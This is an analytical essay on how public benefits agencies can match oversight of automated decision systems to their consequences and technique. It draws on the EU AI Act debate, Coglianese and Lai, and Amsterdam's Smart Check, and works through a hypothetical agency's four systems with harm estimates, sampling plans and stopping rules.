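While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch wanted the law to cover every system that might affect fundamental rights. AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* pointed out that France's family-benefits branch calculates payments with millions of lines of old code. A definition then under discussion would have excluded that code because people wrote its rules. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, also warned that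 a definition limited to complex machine learning could leave gaps in oversight, according to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*. Canada's impact levels come close to AlgorithmWatch's position, since they apply regardless of the technique.

Such a broad approach may cover too much. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes a New York City task force on automated decisions that got stuck on which systems to cover. A city agency complained that the proposed definition might include simple calculations. An agency can manage this problem by quickly setting aside calculations that affect nobody. A more serious gap is that an agency can know how bad a wrong refusal would be and still not know whether to read code, test a model or interview applicants.

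### Technique as well

People who want oversight to depend on technique as well as consequences argue that a check protects people only if it can find the errors a system makes. A lawyer can find a wrong income limit by reading a rule, but reading the weights of a neural network won't show her that it misjudged a claim. Two systems with the same consequences may therefore need different oversight.

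Rudin's argument against black-box models in high-stakes decisions and the French Constitutional Council's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules both make oversight depend on a system's technique. Under the AI Act and the US memorandum on high-impact AI, technique also determines whether the duties apply at all. Differences in technique justify checking an income-averaging calculator differently from a neural network, but they don't justify leaving the calculator unchecked.

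Ebers (2024) criticises the AI Act for a different reason. He argues that some of its main provisions aren't truly based on risk, because the Act doesn't weigh risks against benefits, relies little on evidence and doesn't classify systems case by case. He thinks it regulates some areas too much and others too little. Weighing benefits requires knowing what would happen without the software.

### Comparison with the human process

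Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, make that comparison central. They argue as follows:

1. Officials also make mistakes. They get tired, forget things, favour evidence that fits their beliefs and show racial bias.
2. An agency that rejects software keeps those mistakes, so the fair comparison is with the current process, not with perfection.
3. If software does a particular task better overall, the agency has good reason to use it even though it will sometimes be wrong.

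Some of their evidence is directly about benefits, such as the finding that decisions on American disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Other figures are estimates of what could happen. One study they cite predicts that an algorithm could reduce jailing before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, but this doesn't show what judges would do with the algorithm's advice.

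Coglianese and Lai also say that an agency needs enough money and expertise, a goal it can define mathematically, and plenty of relevant data that match the people the system will assess. In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a US federal advisory body, Coglianese considers making the comparison with the test American courts use to judge whether a procedure is fair. The test weighs the person's interests, the risk of error and the cost to government. He notes that a more accurate algorithm would nearly always win, because it is usually cheaper too.

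He prefers a longer list of criteria, with each process marked plus, minus or mixed on each one. The list can include losses that are hard to value in money, such as the harm done when a system is more accurate overall but makes more mistakes about a racial group that has historically faced discrimination.

In his Brookings Institution paper, Kroll gives reasons to treat automated errors differently, including that they can spread quickly and harm many people. A complex rule may make fewer errors than a simple one, but those errors are less intuitive and harder to challenge. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that systems presented as objective replacements for officials' judgment often build bias in. The Dutch government presented its childcare fraud system this way.

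Error counts can hide the difference Kroll describes. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 300 of 10,000 eligible applicants (3%) at random, while software wrongly refuses 200 (2%), always from the same type of household. If everyone who was refused applies again, officials will refuse about nine of the 300 a second time, while the software will refuse all 200.

Software repeats its errors, but Coglianese and Lai point out that correcting one program may be easier than retraining hundreds of officials. Whether software is better than people therefore depends partly on how soon someone finds its faults. Comparing the two is the right way to decide whether to automate a task, but it can't replace oversight afterwards.

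Few agencies know their officials' error rate. Amsterdam was unusual in measuring its caseworkers' bias before testing Smart Check on live applications. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the city admitted that deciding which past cases had deserved investigation was open to interpretation. An agency can get a better baseline by having several experienced officials independently decide the same sample of claims.

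There are also options besides the current process and the proposed software. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) advises American states to ask first whether to use AI at all. In the Pulitzer Center's article, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied.

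### A division of labour

The first two positions are compatible if the consequences of a system's errors determine how much oversight it gets, and its technique, rule-based or machine-learning, determines what kind. This is a good starting point, but there is a counterexample to each half of this rule.

Suppose an agency must check that applicants for a pension are at least 67. It could apply a one-line rule to the date of birth in the population register, or use a language model to read scanned letters. A wrong refusal does the same harm either way. But a few tests may be enough for the rule, while the language model would need regular checks on a sample of its decisions for as long as the agency used it. The technique therefore affects how much oversight a system needs, as well as what kind.

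When an agency is about to stop someone's only income, that person should be able to give their side to an official first. This applies whether a written rule or a neural network produced the decision, because with either one, correcting a mistake later may not undo the harm.

The consequences of a system's errors determine how much harm the agency may leave uncorrected and whether outputs must be checked before they take effect. Whether the system uses rules or machine learning determines where people should look for errors and how much work it takes to find them.

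### Four systems in one agency

A hypothetical benefits agency uses four systems. A rule-based router sends each letter to a team by form number, and a rule-based calculator works out monthly payments for 20,000 households. A glass-box model scores claims for fraud and automatically suspends payment on those it flags. A language model summarises medical files for officials who decide disability claims.

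The agency can make a rough estimate of the harm each system does in a year:

yearly harm = volume × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

Severity here is the average loss to a person, in euros, from an error that nobody catches in time. All the inputs below are invented. The fraud figures come from the earlier example in which 980 of 1,140 flags were wrong.

| System | Yearly volume | Error rate | Not caught | Severity | Yearly harm |
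|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter router | 200,000 letters | 0.5% | 10% | €50 | €5,000 |
| Payment calculator | 240,000 payments | 0.5% | 80% | €100 | €96,000 |
| Fraud score | 10,000 claims | 9.8% | 90% | €500 | €441,000 |
| File summariser | 5,000 files | 4% | 50% | €1,000 | €100,000 |

The situations behind the averages are quite different. Of the 100 letters the router leaves in the wrong place, 99 may do no harm and one may be an appeal worth €5,000. The calculator's 1,200 wrong payments could all come from one faulty rule that affects 100 households every month. The estimate also leaves out the fear an investigation causes and the 40 improper claims the fraud score misses. The estimate is more useful for ranking the systems than for deciding exactly what to spend on each.

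The calculation also helps identify which input to change. Investigations can delay payments that people badly need, according to the Pulitzer Center's article about Amsterdam. If the agency kept paying people during an investigation, the average loss from a wrong flag might fall from €500 to €50, which would reduce the yearly harm to €44,100 without any extra reviews. The agency would lose some money on improper claims, so it might still prefer to suspend payments and have officials check each flag first.

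Checking 1,140 flagged claims at 20 minutes each would take 380 hours. If officials caught 80% of the wrong flags before a suspension, the yearly harm would fall to €98,000, saving claimants about €900 per hour of checking. Officials might also clear some of the 160 improper claims by mistake, so the agency would have to measure both kinds of error.

Approving every payment would be a much worse use of time than checking a sample. At two minutes each, 240,000 payments would take 8,000 hours, and an official who repeated the calculator's steps would reproduce any mistake in the rule. Recalculating 50 random payments a month from the original documents, at half an hour each, takes 300 hours a year. If 0.5% of payments contain errors, the chance of sampling at least one is 22% in a month and 95% over a year. Because sampling can take months to find an error, the agency should also test each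 new rule on invented households before releasing it.

Suppose officials using the summariser propose to refuse 1,500 of the 5,000 claims. Before each refusal, a second official could read the full file without the summary.

| | Letter router | Payment calculator | Fraud score | File summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Old letters with known destinations | Invented households, with answers from a benefits lawyer | Claims from a later year, compared by group | Old files in which officials have marked the key facts |
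| Case approval | None | None | Every flag, before suspension | Second reading before a refusal |
| Random sample | 50 letters a month | 50 payments a month | 500 unflagged claims a year | 300 files a year |
| Monitoring | Letters that teams forward to each other | Sudden changes by household type | Wrong flags by group | How often officials open the full file |
| Appeal | Deadline counted from the letter's arrival | Recalculation from documents | Chance to answer the reason for the flag | Access to the summary and the file |
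| Stopping rule | Three wrong letters in a month's sample | Any confirmed fault stops that rule from cutting payments | Under 10% of flags correct in a quarter | Eight serious omissions in a quarter's sample |
| Hours a year | 10 | 300 | 547 | 1,200 |
| Hours if people approved every case | 1,667 | 8,000 | 3,333 | 3,333 |

The hours are based on one minute for each sampled letter, 20 minutes for each claim and 40 for each medical file, and exclude work before release. The checks take about 2,060 hours a year, compared with more than 16,000 if people approved every letter, payment, claim and summary.

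A stopping rule has to allow for chance. About 14% of the fraud flags should be correct, but with 95 flags a month, the share would fall below 10% in roughly one month in eight even if nothing had changed. With 285 flags a quarter, that would happen in only about 2% of quarters.

The agency should agree on the rule before anyone has a disappointing result to defend. Amsterdam promised in the Dutch Algorithm Register to determine after the pilot whether Smart Check was better for residents. When the results came in, the people in charge still disagreed about whether to continue.

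The agency also needs people who can do the work when the software stops working. Coglianese and Lai recommend running a new system alongside officials at first, and continuing to test it before the agency permanently loses those officials' skills.

### Technique against consequence

The same reasoning gives a general guide. Each column adds to the checks in the columns to its left.

| | Routine administration | In between | Consequential use |
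|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based system | Test the limits of each rule and respond to complaints | Monitor totals and check a small sample (the letter router) | Have a lawyer compare rules with the law, recalculate a sample from documents, offer appeals, and search for everyone a fault affected (the payment calculator) |
| Glass-box model | Test on cases held out of training | Sample outputs and compare groups | Approve harmful outputs, decide a sample of the rest without seeing the score, and offer appeals (the fraud score) |
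| Black-box model, including language models | Test the complete service, and again after each update | Compare a sample of outputs with the originals | Show why a readable model won't do, have a person decide from the original evidence, and offer appeals (the file summariser) |

The summariser is in the last column because officials rely on it for evidence about a person's health, even though the Commission's draft guidelines could exempt a similar tool from the AI Act's high-risk rules. If officials always read the full file first and used the summary only to find pages, the summariser would belong in the middle column. The agency could justify using a language model here because no readable model can summarise free text as flexibly. That justification would not apply to the fraud score, whose inputs are a few facts about each claim.

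### When to change the level of oversight

A new use of a system should trigger a review before it starts. If managers begin using the letter router to decide which claims officials open first, its effect on people changes even though its code doesn't. A supplier's update should also trigger a review, because good results from the previous version may not apply to the new one.

Changes in the data matter most for learned models. The agency can compare this month's claims with those used in training and investigate if, say, the share of self-employed applicants has doubled. A redesigned form can also disrupt a rule-based system, because the router will fail if the form number has moved.

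Before a change in the law takes effect, lawyers and programmers should check the written rules. The fraud score also needs attention, because its model was trained on claims that officials judged under the old law.

Rising reversals on appeal are harder to interpret. If the agency reverses 30 of 300 appeals one year and 60 of 600 the next, the reversal rate is still 10%, but the agency has found twice as many wrong decisions. The software may have got worse, or a new advice centre may have helped more people to appeal. Checking a random sample of all decisions can show which is more likely. As with overrides, reversals that cluster around one rule are a reason to examine that rule immediately.

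Some problems appear only once a system is in use. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in algorithms, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Good results before release are therefore not enough reason to stop monitoring a system.

An agency can reduce oversight when it has evidence from real cases. If officials decide 300 random claims without seeing the software's output, then compare the results and find no software errors, the software's error rate is probably below 1%. That may be low enough to stop having people approve each order in a system that buys stationery, but the same rate could still mean up to 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 disability claims. The agency should remove one check at a time and keep reviewing random cases so that it can tell if errors increase. It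 should keep appeals even if the error rate is low, because people still need a way to get wrong decisions corrected.

### The costs of too much oversight

Delays caused by checking can harm more people than the errors it prevents. If officials had to spend 20 minutes on each of the 10,000 claims, they would need 3,333 hours a year. Two officials with 1,600 working hours each would fall behind by 400 claims in the first year, and most of the people waiting would be entitled to their money. Backlogs in human processes can be far larger. According to The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), the US tax authority estimated in early 2022 that up to 35 million tax returns were waiting, and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to process them.

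Too many approvals also make people less attentive. An official who spent two minutes on each payment would review 225 a day, and about one would be wrong. The experiments with doctors suggest that many reviewers would miss it. A second signature may help less than managers expect. Coglianese and Lai describe how people tend to make less effort when they share responsibility, and two officials who each rely on the other might both miss the same error.

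If strict rules apply only to software, an agency can also end up returning to a human process that nobody checks. In the Pulitzer Center's article, Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials. Part of the answer is that software can repeat the same mistake across many cases, but that doesn't justify ignoring officials' mistakes. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.
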